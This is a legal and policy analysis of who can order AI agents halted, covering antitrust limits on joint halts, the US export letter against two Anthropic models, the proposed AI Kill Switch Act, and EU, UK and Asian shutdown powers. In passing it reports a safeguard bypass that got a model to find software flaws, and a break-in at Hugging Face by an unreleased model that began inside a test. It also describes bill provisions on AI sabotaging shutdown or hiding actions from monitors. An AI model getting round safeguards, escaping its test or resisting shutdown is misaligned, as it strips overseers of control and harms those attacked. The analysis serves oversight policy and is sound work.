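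The card networks come closest to having members, because the banks that join Visa or Mastercard must follow the network's rules. A network could set a rule for when banks should suspend agents' tokens. But that rule would not bind model providers, cloud hosts or marketplaces, and without a government supervisor the network would be exposed to antitrust claims. The other companies could form an association and promise to obey its halts, but *Silver* suggests that this promise would not excuse a later boycott.

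A joint halt poses a technical problem because agents have no common measure of danger comparable to a fall in the S&P 500. Anyone can calculate that fall, and exchanges can stop trading without knowing its cause. Marketplaces could count how often an account reorders the same goods before the last delivery arrives, but that count would mean little for an agent that sends messages or edits files. Different kinds of agents would probably need different triggers.

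The companies could agree on a measure themselves, but only legislation could give them a mandate and a supervisor with powers like the SEC's.

Even with all four elements, a halt on agents would differ from a market-wide trading halt. When the S&P 500 falls by 7%, the exchanges stop trading for everyone, so no trader gains an advantage by continuing to trade. A halt on faulty agents stops some businesses from buying while their competitors continue. This resembles cutting Silver's wires more than closing the market, so those businesses have a stronger claim to reasons and a hearing than traders do in a market-wide halt.

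### The three marketplaces in the purchasing case

Suppose the three marketplaces agree to refuse all orders from the ten thousand purchasing agents, but most of the agents turn out to be working properly. A five-hour halt would cost lawful users $10 million. If those users could prove an antitrust violation and recover damages for the whole loss, tripling would bring the total to $30 million, and they could collect all of it from any one marketplace.

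That is only half an hour of unwanted orders in a real loop. But the businesses pay for the loop, so each marketplace has a financial reason to wait, even when a halt would save far more than it costs.

The three marketplaces could reduce the legal risk by agreeing on less. A marketplace that spots the loop could warn the affected businesses, the model provider and the card network, none of which need be a competitor. It could also send the other two marketplaces a description of the fault, without customer lists, prices or a request to block anyone. Each could then check its own orders and decide for itself whether to halt any agents.

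Advance consent would work better still. Each business could instruct all three marketplaces to refuse its agents' repeat orders whenever any one of them reports a loop. Each marketplace would then be following its customer's instruction rather than keeping a promise to its rivals, and the business would find it hard to call the result a boycott. The instruction could also let the marketplaces' systems act on a report automatically, avoiding discussion that costs $1 million a minute.

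## What can the United States government order?

As of December 2026, no US law gives the federal government a general power to halt AI agents. The government can still stop some agents with laws written for other purposes. In June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about exports, and two of the company's models went offline worldwide. Sanctions and court orders can also reach cloud hosts and payment networks, but they require a foreign threat or a broken law, so they are poorly suited to agents that are merely faulty. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before Congress, would come closer to a general power, but it would cover only the largest models, and mostly after serious harm.

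### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had safeguards that blocked most cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted organisations that defend computer systems.

Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. Lutnick wrote that the company needed a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). "Foreign person" includes people in the United States who are neither citizens nor lawful permanent residents, so the requirement applied to some of Anthropic's staff.

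The letter did not restrict American users, but everyone lost access because it took effect immediately and Anthropic could not check nationality in real time. Anthropic's other models stayed available. A provider that knew who its users were could have complied with a much narrower halt.

The two sides disagreed about how dangerous Fable 5 was. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around its safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, presented the government's case. He said that the technique enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

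Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, gives a milder account. According to Anthropic, officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow technique that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic later acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. But according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every other model it tested could do the same, including its own small Haiku 4.5.

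The bypass was real, but the two sides disagreed about whether it mattered. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two tests a government might apply. The first is whether a model gives an adversary something new, and the second is whether it has a dangerous capability at all. Anthropic's defence works only under the first. The second is easier to apply, and Hoefer thinks there is a serious argument for it, because nobody can take back a capability once it has spread. But nearly every advanced model would fail it. On the public evidence, Anthropic has the better case, since it described tests that others could repeat and the government published none. Officials may have had other reasons. Hoefer mentions a single-source report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, though Anthropic says nobody raised this with it.

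Access returned in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for Anthropic's foreign employees and for a list of approved organisations, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. Mythos 5 came back first even though it had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, presumably because the government knew who would be using it. Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

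Four House members from both parties had asked Lutnick on 18 June what evidence he had relied on and what would persuade him to lift the order. They also asked whether the department had followed the consultation process that the export statute sets out for emerging technologies, according to the letter from Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

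### Is using a model remotely an export?

BIS normally changes export rules by publishing new ones. It can also require a company to get a licence for a particular export by sending it an "is informed" letter, which takes effect at once, without public comment. In August 2022, BIS used such a letter to restrict Nvidia's sales of certain chips to China and Russia.

Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) by the law firm Mayer Brown. The first is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The second is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Mayer Brown considers it unprecedented to use these grounds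 against every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

Whether Anthropic was exporting anything is a harder question. When someone in Canada sends Fable 5 a question, the model stays on Anthropic's servers and only an answer crosses the border. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no underlying technology or source code is transferred.

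For foreign nationals inside the United States, the government relies on the idea of a "deemed export", the release of controlled technology or source code to them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a prompt releases neither. Users never see the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release.

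The government might answer that a rival can extract much of a model's ability by training another model on its replies to huge numbers of questions. According to the same article, the rules on deemed exports weaken this argument because they exclude the version of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from that version.

Rozenshtein also raises the possibility that an answer explaining how to build a controlled cyber weapon might itself be controlled "technology", and the answer does reach the user. This argument is more convincing, but it would justify blocking dangerous answers rather than all use. To defend the whole order, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters were inadequate.

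In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access to items under its rules. The vote suggests many members doubted that BIS already had this power, and under the existing rules they seem to be right. A court may not settle the question soon. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order, but the government withdrew the controls a week later, which may leave the judge with nothing to decide.

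BIS has since regulated remote computing in a less contested way. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters or parents in China and other arms-embargoed countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the details. Because the rule covers the chips, BIS does not have to treat each use of a model as an export. To comply, a data centre might turn away a Chinese company's agents, whether or not the agents worked properly.

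Neither approach would help with the purchasing agents. BIS could send a letter to their model provider, or to a cloud host that sells access to the model, but only if there were a risk involving foreign users, and there is none when four hundred American businesses buy too much printer paper.

### Other powers that might reach running agents

*Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) surveys the laws that the government might use to oversee advanced AI. The table lists those most likely to apply to agents already running, along with court injunctions.

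| Power | Who acts | Trigger | Against whom | Hosts and payment networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | The President, usually through the Treasury | A declared emergency over a threat largely from abroad | Anyone under US jurisdiction who deals with the foreign target | Both |
| Defense Production Act, Title I | The President or an agency | National defence needs | Suppliers of materials, services and facilities | Hosts, in theory; payment networks, very doubtfully |
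| Communications Act, section 706 | The President | For radio, war or another national emergency; for wires, war or the threat of it | Owners of radio stations and wire facilities | Network operators; others mainly by cutting their connections |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | The FTC | An unfair or deceptive business practice | Most businesses, but not banks | Both, if they broke the law themselves |
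| Injunction | A federal court, when the government or a private party sues | A legal claim and a threat of irreparable harm | Defendants and those who knowingly act with them | Both, if the order covers them |

Of these powers, sanctions are the best suited to stopping payments. When the Treasury puts a foreign person on its sanctions list, American banks, card networks and cloud hosts must generally stop dealing with that person. The Treasury could therefore cut off a foreign criminal's agents at several halting points at once. The sanctions statute exempts personal communications and "informational materials", and Bullock and colleagues consider it unclear whether these exemptions cover a model's weights.

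Sanctions also need a person or property to act on. In 2022, the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that obscures the trail of cryptocurrency payments. A federal appeals court ruled in November 2024 that the Treasury could not block the service's unchangeable programs, because nobody could own them and so they were not property. An agent on a rented server is easier to reach with sanctions, since somebody holds the account.

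Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the President put defence contracts first and allocate materials, services and facilities. An official could in theory direct a host to give its servers to defence work instead of a customer's agents. Presidents have not used the allocation power since the Cold War, according to Bullock and colleagues, and its usual purpose is to get things made. Congress's 2019 renewal of the power ran until September 2025, so any later use depends on an extension.

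Section 708 of the same Act may be more useful to companies that want to halt agents together. It gives them a defence to antitrust claims when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the President has approved for national defence. Bullock and colleagues suggest that the section could cover an agreement to pause the training of new models. An agreement to stop agents that attack power stations might also qualify. However, the companies would need approval in advance, and a reordering loop has little to do with defence.

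Section 706 of the Communications Act lets the President close certain communications facilities. Bullock and colleagues say that its reference to "devices" might include computers and servers, though they think the government is unlikely to use it. That reading is doubtful, because the only devices the President may close are those suitable as navigational aids beyond five miles. The President may close wire facilities only during war or the threat of war, and doing so would disconnect everyone who relied on them.

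The FTC can act against a company whose practices cause substantial harm to consumers, if consumers cannot reasonably avoid the harm and the benefits do not outweigh it. It can issue an order after its own hearing, ask a court for an injunction or negotiate a settlement. In December 2023, it announced a settlement that barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years, because the chain's system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. Rite Aid had stopped using the system in 2020, so the settlement mainly prevented it from starting again.

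A court can issue an injunction within days, but the government must first identify a law that somebody has broken or is about to break. In the Coreflood case, it relied on laws against fraud and illegal interception. A businessman who buys too much paper by mistake has committed neither. An order against a customer also does not automatically bind an innocent host. To reach the host, the government can name it as a defendant or ask the court to use the All Writs Act. In 1977, the Supreme Court upheld an order under that Act that made a telephone company help with an investigation.

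### What Executive Order 14,409 leaves out

President Trump signed Executive Order 14,409 on 2 June 2026, ten days before the letter to Anthropic. It sets up a voluntary framework for the government to work with AI companies on security. Perez points out that the order recognises the risks of agents but does not specify who may halt one. Under Section 3(c), nothing in Section 3 authorises mandatory licensing or advance approval for the development of new models. Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into or damage computers, but it does not provide a way to stop an attack.

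The order also contains no trigger for a halt, no list of companies that must obey and no rule for restarting. The President could not have filled all these gaps alone, because an executive order can direct agencies to use their powers but generally cannot give them new powers over private companies.

Three days later, the administration issued a memorandum, NSPM-11, on AI used for national security. It directs officials to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on unless the government knows and approves. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* contrasts this with the government's action a week later, when it made Anthropic cut off allied governments that were relying on its models. Under the memorandum, a model provider that wanted to stop every agent running on a faulty model, across all platforms, might need government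 approval before it stopped the military's.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would allow

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) (H.R. 9917) would create a power specifically to halt AI. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. At the end of November, it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January 2027. If Congress doesn't, a member would have to reintroduce it.

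The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices. To be covered, a company must operate such a system, or a product that incorporates one, and offer it to others through a hosted service or similar channel. It must also have earned at least $500 million from that system or product in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates' income. A cloud host that sells access to a large model could meet this test, but a card network that only processes an agent's payments would not. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update both definitions every year, so these limits could change without another vote in Congress.

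The bill would require covered companies to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the whole system down. They would have to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning of it. If the Secretary determined, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, that an incident had occurred, the Secretary could order any proportionate action. The bill also covers notice and appeals.

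Ordinary violations could cost a company up to $2 million a day, and violations of the emergency provisions up to $20 million a day. The Secretary would first have to give the company notice and an opportunity for a hearing. At the higher rate, a company with $500 million in annual revenue from its model would owe a full year of that revenue after 25 days, so most companies would probably comply before contesting the order.

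### The bill and the ten thousand purchasing agents

Even if the purchasing agents' model and its provider both meet the bill's thresholds, the Secretary would still have to show that the loop was a covered incident.

| Covered incident | Would the loop qualify? |
|---|---|
| Unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage | After 100 minutes at the earliest, and later if the businesses can return the goods |
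| Sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, or interference with it | Only if the agents resist a halt |
| The system's concealment of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | No, because the agents hide nothing |
| Loss of control, in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend | Doubtful, because restocking is the intended goal and the agents have wrong information about it |

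For the first 100 minutes, the Secretary would therefore probably have no power to order a halt, even if everybody could see the damage coming. Elsewhere in the bill, the Secretary must consider requiring companies to have graduated measures, such as throttling, ready for a "credible risk" of an incident. But the emergency power applies only once an incident "has occurred". Lawmakers could close much of this gap by letting the Secretary order a short throttle or suspension on strong evidence that the damage was about to reach $100 million.

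The delay matters less when an agent hides its actions or resists shutdown, because those incidents count regardless of how much damage they cause. But incidents during "structured testing" do not count. Broadband Breakfast notes that the Hugging Face break-in began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI might therefore argue that the bill would not have covered the break-in, which preceded it, although the attack on Hugging Face took place outside the test environment.

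The Secretary could do nothing under the bill about agents running on a model that cost $20 million to develop, however much the agents spent. Models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, create a different gap. A large host that sold access to one might be covered, but a business running its own copy would not be, because it does not offer the model to others. The original developer could not shut that copy down either.

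Even a valid government order would not require the marketplaces or the card network to stop. The government could best use it to make the provider suspend only the repeat orders, with the marketplaces helping to identify them.

### When a government request becomes coercion

Officials can also ask a company to stop a system. OpenAI showed the government what GPT-5.6 could do before releasing it. At the government's request, it limited the first release, on 26 June, to a "small group of trusted partners", whose participation it had disclosed to officials. Perez reports that OpenAI complied under protest and that the delay rested on voluntary agreements, not an order. The general release followed in July.

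Government officials may criticise a group and urge others to avoid it, but they may not use threats to make a company punish or suppress speech for them. The Supreme Court applied this rule unanimously in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo regulated insurers and banks in New York. The NRA, a gun-rights group, alleged that she told the insurance market Lloyd's she would be less interested in pursuing its breaches of insurance law if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court held that the NRA had described a violation of the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Courts distinguish persuasion from coercion by looking at the official's words, tone and power over the company, whether the company saw a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

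An official can violate the First Amendment by pressuring companies he has no power to regulate. In 2015, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, wrote to Visa and Mastercard demanding that they stop processing payments for Backpage, a website that carried adult advertisements. Both companies withdrew. The sheriff could not regulate either company, but a federal appeals court found that he had probably violated the First Amendment and ordered him to stop. An official who pressures payment networks as a quick way to halt an agent's activity everywhere risks a similar order.

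Users have a harder time challenging this kind of pressure than the company that receives it does. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users sued, alleging that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and other subjects. The Supreme Court rejected their request for an injunction, six to three, without deciding whether the pressure was lawful. It found that the platforms had their own reasons for removing posts and that the plaintiffs had not shown that officials were likely to cause further removals.

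On the public facts, the request to OpenAI was probably lawful. OpenAI had agreed to work with the government in 2024, the restriction was brief, and no threat has become public. But two weeks earlier, the government had shut down a competitor's models after, by Sacks's account, the competitor refused a request. OpenAI would have had good reason to expect similar treatment, whether or not anyone mentioned it. If officials had threatened an export letter because they disliked what the model said, *Vullo* would give OpenAI a strong claim. A threat based on a real cybersecurity risk would be easier to defend, if the government had the power it threatened to use.

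OpenAI's customers could cite the company's public statement that it had limited the release at the government's request, which is clearer evidence that the government caused the restriction than the plaintiffs had in *Murthy*. But an injunction would do little for them now that the model is available. They would also have to persuade a court that releasing a model counts as speech, or that the delay denied them speech they had a right to receive.

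*Vullo* offers less protection to the purchasing agents, because an order for printer paper expresses little. An official who learned of the loop could lawfully call the card network, describe the repeated orders and ask it to investigate. If the official threatened an unrelated investigation unless the network blocked all four hundred businesses, the businesses would have a weak free-speech argument and would have to argue instead that the threat exceeded the official's legal powers. Without a formal order, the card network would have to justify the halt to its member banks and their customers as its own decision.

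## What can European, British and Asian authorities order?

The European Commission can require a company to withdraw a general-purpose AI model from the EU market, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine companies that refuse. The EU's other powers under its AI Act mostly concern high-risk uses, and the duties they enforce will not apply until at least December 2027. In certain emergencies, officials in South Korea and Vietnam can demand that a company shut down a running AI system. The United Kingdom has general emergency powers but none written for AI, and its government rejected an AI "kill switch" in September 2026.

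### A faulty hiring agent under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess people's credit or control power grids. Suppose an employer uses an agent to read applications, email rejections and book interviews, and after an update it starts rejecting everyone over fifty. Once the high-risk duties take effect, the employer would have to act first.

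Under Article 26(5) of the Act, the employer, as a "deployer", must suspend its use of a system and tell the provider and the national authority without undue delay if it has reason to think that the system, even when used according to the instructions, may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Age discrimination would qualify. But the employer stops only its own use, so the agent would keep rejecting older applicants at every other company that had installed it. Perez also points out that deployers depend heavily on what the provider tells them, because the provider writes the instructions and deployers cannot inspect the model.

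The "provider" here is the company that markets the agent, which may not be the company that runs the model. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think the agent breaches the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The provider can often do this for every customer at once. However, a recruitment firm that puts its own name on another company's hiring agent generally takes over the provider's duties. The original developer, which may still run the agent, must give the firm information and technical access, but Perez notes that the Act requires this help for compliance checks, not for stopping the system. The duty to disable the agent could therefore pass to a firm that cannot do so.

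If the companies don't fix the problem, a national market surveillance authority can evaluate the agent under Article 79. If it finds a breach, it gives the responsible company up to 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall the agent. If the company fails to do so, the authority must restrict or recall the agent. If the Commission then finds the measure justified, every other member state must restrict the agent too. Article 82 lets an authority act against a high-risk system that complies with every rule but is still dangerous, though other member states need not do the same.

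An authority can set a deadline much shorter than 15 working days, and would need to if the agent were rejecting people every hour. Perez finds another weakness in these provisions, which specify whom each company must notify but never require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped.

### The Commission's power over models

The European Commission supervises general-purpose models, which can serve many agents at once. Under *Article 93*, it may request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". Although this is worded as a request, a provider that ignores it risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

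The process usually starts with a conversation between the provider and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Office can open a "structured dialogue" and that the Commission can make any commitments the provider offers legally binding. The provider normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts, but the Commission can skip this step in an urgent case.

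Withdrawing a model would be an extreme response to the faulty hiring agent, because thousands of unrelated businesses might depend on the same model. Article 75 allows a narrower response when one company develops both the model and the agent, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT Agent. The AI Office then has the powers of a market surveillance authority over the agent itself.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which commits them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model if its systemic risks are unacceptable. The Code counts people losing the ability to shut a model down as a systemic risk. But each company decides whether its own model's risks are acceptable.

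### What the "stop" button settles

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the person overseeing a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". The provider must build this function, and the deployer must assign someone who can use it.

The Act does not define a safe state. For the hiring agent, it might mean sending no more emails, or it might mean finishing the interview booking in progress so that no candidate arrives to find no interviewer. The Act also doesn't identify which halting points the button must control. A button that stops the agent's program could leave a hundred rejections queued at the company's email service. No public authority may press the button itself, so an authority that wants the agent stopped must order a company to do it.

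### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act, has been in force since 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to uses such as hiring and credit, and the later one to AI in products that EU safety laws already cover.

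The delay covers the stop function in Article 14, the provider's duty in Article 20 and the deployer's duty in Article 26. The powers of national authorities in Articles 79 to 83 have applied since 2 August 2026, but an authority that investigated the hiring agent today could not find a breach of duties that have not started. It could still act against practices the Act has banned since February 2025, such as manipulating people into decisions that cause them significant harm.

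The Act's most drastic power, in Article 93, is already in force because the Omnibus did not postpone it. Most of the milder powers are not yet in force.

Data protection law fills part of the gap. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an authority can temporarily ban a company from processing personal data, as Italy's did to OpenAI on 30 March 2023. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy the next day and restored it on 28 April, after making changes. The hiring agent handles applicants' personal data, so an authority could stop it the same way without waiting for December 2027.

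### Crisis powers and the banks' technology suppliers

Article 36 of the Digital Services Act, an EU law of 2022, covers crises that seriously threaten public security or public health. If a board of national regulators recommends it, the Commission can require very large platforms and search engines to assess whether their services contribute significantly to the threat, and to take proportionate measures against it. A service is "very large" if at least 45 million people in the EU use it each month. The requirement can last three months, and the Commission can extend it by up to three more.

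If agents were spreading false evacuation orders during a flood, the Commission could use Article 36 to make a large social network act against them. The network would choose the measures, so it might slow the agents' posts instead of closing their accounts. The power also covers at least one marketplace where agents shop, because Amazon's store is on the Commission's list of very large platforms. It does not cover cloud hosts, and a glut of printer paper is unlikely to count as a threat to public security.

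The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, addresses the financial sector's dependence on technology companies. In November 2025, the EU's financial supervisors named 19 suppliers as critical, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The supervisors can inspect them and make recommendations. If a supplier does not address a serious risk, a national authority can, as a last resort, require banks to suspend their use of the service.

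This power could stop a bank's own agents, but the order goes to the bank, so other customers' agents would keep running on the same servers. It is also slow, because a supplier has 60 days to tell the supervisors whether it will follow their recommendations.

### Britain's existing powers

Several British laws could stop some agent activity, although Parliament did not write any of them for agents.

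| Law | What it allows | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Communications Act 2003 | A minister can have Ofcom, the communications regulator, suspend or restrict a network operator's service | The minister must be protecting national security, public safety or public health |
| Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | Ministers can make emergency regulations, which could include orders to switch off servers | Existing law must be inadequate; the regulations lapse after 30 days, or after seven unless Parliament approves them |
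| Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, as amended in 2023 | Financial regulators can give directions to suppliers that the Treasury has designated as critical | The supplier must be important to the financial system |
| Online Safety Act 2023 | A court can order payment companies to stop serving a website or app, and internet providers to block it | The service must have failed in its duties, mostly over illegal or harmful content |

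The Online Safety Act unusually lets a regulator seek orders against several kinds of company to stop one service. A law on agents could borrow that arrangement but would need a different trigger. The emergency regulations could go furthest, but ministers did not use them even during the coronavirus pandemic, so they would be unlikely to use them for anything short of a catastrophe.

### The kill switch that Britain rejected

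The British government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 12 November 2025, according to the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025). Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* explains that the Bill would extend British cybersecurity rules to data centres and to certain companies that serve the UK from abroad. Part 4 would let ministers give directions for national security. Ministers might use these directions to make a power company disconnect a compromised agent, but some members of Parliament wanted a more explicit power.

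New Clause 12, a proposal that came before the House of Commons on 16 June 2026, would have let ministers take powers to order the shutdown of a data centre or of an AI system running in one. According to the text in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), the minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that AI had contributed to a security or operational failure that posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption to essential services.

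The clause was more detailed than most laws on stopping AI. Data centres would have had to install shutdown equipment, rehearse shutdowns, and complete a review before restarting. The minister would have had to report to Parliament within seven days. A company could have asked the High Court to cancel some of the measures or award compensation.

The clause did not become part of the Bill. In the House of Lords, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed similar powers as a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The government refused, arguing that blocking a dangerous model inside Britain would do little if the model remained available elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which cites a BBC report.

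That is a good argument against trying to suppress a dangerous capability from London, but it is less convincing for an agent that is already causing harm. If the agent runs on a server in Slough, shutting down the server stops it there, and the operator may need hours to move it abroad. The government is right, however, that the proposed power would have achieved little against an agent running in Virginia. ITPro's article argues that British companies also need to depend less on foreign technology. The Commons had rejected a proposal for a government strategy on that subject by 255 votes to 77, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*.

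By October, the government had moved a little. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, told Parliament that officials were "taking the first steps" towards a plan for incidents in which agents cause serious harm. He said the government was considering changes to the Bill, which was still in the Lords, to deal with loss of control and to make companies report near misses, but he did not announce a shutdown power. Later that month, Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reported that the government had proposed a clause giving it broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. Inspections could help ministers judge whether a halt was justified, but inspecting a company in California would require its cooperation.

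### Shutdown orders in South Korea, China and Vietnam

Perez reproduces the binding provisions in all three countries.

| Law | Who may order a halt | Whom they may order | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization (provision dates from 2020) | The head of any central government agency | Developers, users and providers of the technology | To prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies |
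| South Korea, Framework Act on AI (in force since January 2026) | The Minister of Science and ICT | Companies that develop AI or offer services that use it | After an investigation finds a breach of the Act |
| China, measures on generative AI (August 2023) | The relevant regulators | Service providers | When a provider refuses to correct a breach, or the circumstances are serious |
| China, measures on human-like AI (July 2026) | The relevant regulators | Providers of human-like interactive services | When a provider refuses to correct a breach, or the circumstances are serious |
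| Vietnam, Law on AI (March 2026) | The competent state agencies | Mainly developers and providers | After a serious incident, when necessary |

South Korea's older law is the most direct. An official "may request" an emergency shutdown, and the company must comply unless it has good cause to refuse. But the law only lets the science minister recommend that companies build a shutdown function, so an official could demand a shutdown from a company that cannot carry it out quickly. Perez also doubts that the power would work in an emergency, because the law gives it to every agency head and puts no one in charge. The newer Act lets the minister order a company to end a violation, but only after an investigation. The fine for disobeying is at most 30 million won, about $20,000.

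China's rules are mostly designed to control information. Under the 2023 measures, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it. The 2026 measures, which cover services such as AI companions, also require providers to limit or stop the service when they discover a major security threat, and to keep the relevant records. Regulators generally order a suspension only after a warning or an order to correct the problem has failed.

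Vietnam's law requires developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and the authorities can also require a suspension. For systems already running when the law took effect, the authorities can act on a risk of serious harm during a transition of 12 months, or 18 months in healthcare, education and finance. This power is useful because it lets them act before an incident occurs.

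Of these laws, only Vietnam's could plausibly apply to the ten thousand purchasing agents. The older Korean law requires a threat to someone's life, which the reordering loop does not pose, and an order for printer paper isn't illegal content. The loop might count as a serious incident in Vietnam if the authorities gave enough weight to financial losses.

### Perez's survey of forty instruments

Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stopping requirements in only seven: the EU AI Act, the five Asian laws in the table above and California's AI Transparency Act. The Californian law is a weak example. A company must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has modified an AI system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated, but the system keeps running for everyone else.

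The proportion matters less than it seems to, because thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots, and several others are voluntary standards or company policies that could never have bound anyone. Perez also left out general laws, such as those on vehicles, and does not claim the list is complete. Authorities can sometimes halt AI without an AI law, as Italy's order against ChatGPT shows.

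His findings about the gaps in the seven laws are more useful. Only three, the EU law, the Vietnamese law and South Korea's older law, address an AI system in operation. The others deal with a service or a customer's use of it. None of the forty instruments provides for a halt at several points at once, and none covers the server that runs an agent's program, the chips or the electricity supply. An official who invoked one of these laws against the purchasing agents' model provider would therefore need separate authority over the two cloud hosts.

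None of the seven fully sets out how a halt should proceed, what evidence companies must preserve or when the system may restart. China's duty to keep records is a partial exception. Britain's rejected clause would have gone further on restarting by requiring a review first.

The laws also rely heavily on what AI companies know about their own systems. In the purchasing case, a marketplace might notice the loop first. It could complain to a market surveillance authority under the EU AI Act, but the authority would only have to take the complaint into account.

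### How far an order reaches

An order to stop an agent in one country may leave it running in others. Canadian and EU courts have handled this problem differently in cases about Google's search results.

Equustek, a company in British Columbia, made equipment that lets industrial machines communicate. Its former distributor, Datalink, used Equustek's trade secrets to make a competing product, left the province and kept selling online in defiance of court orders. Google removed 345 of Datalink's web pages from its Canadian search results, but Datalink moved its products to new pages. A court then ordered Google to remove Datalink's websites from its search results worldwide.

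The Supreme Court of Canada upheld that order in *Google v. Equustek* (2017), by seven votes to two, even though Google had not broken any law. Most of Datalink's sales were to buyers outside Canada, so an order limited to Canada would not have stopped the harm. Google then persuaded a federal court in California to block enforcement of the order in the United States. In 2018, the Canadian court that had issued the order refused to change it, because Google could obey it without breaking American law.

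The EU's Court of Justice was more cautious in *Google v. CNIL* (2019). CNIL, France's data protection authority, had fined Google €100,000 for refusing to remove certain links about individuals from its search results worldwide. The court held that EU law required Google to remove the links only from its results in the EU, and to discourage people there from finding them through its foreign sites. But it left national authorities free to order worldwide removal if their own law allows it and they have weighed privacy against the public's access to information.

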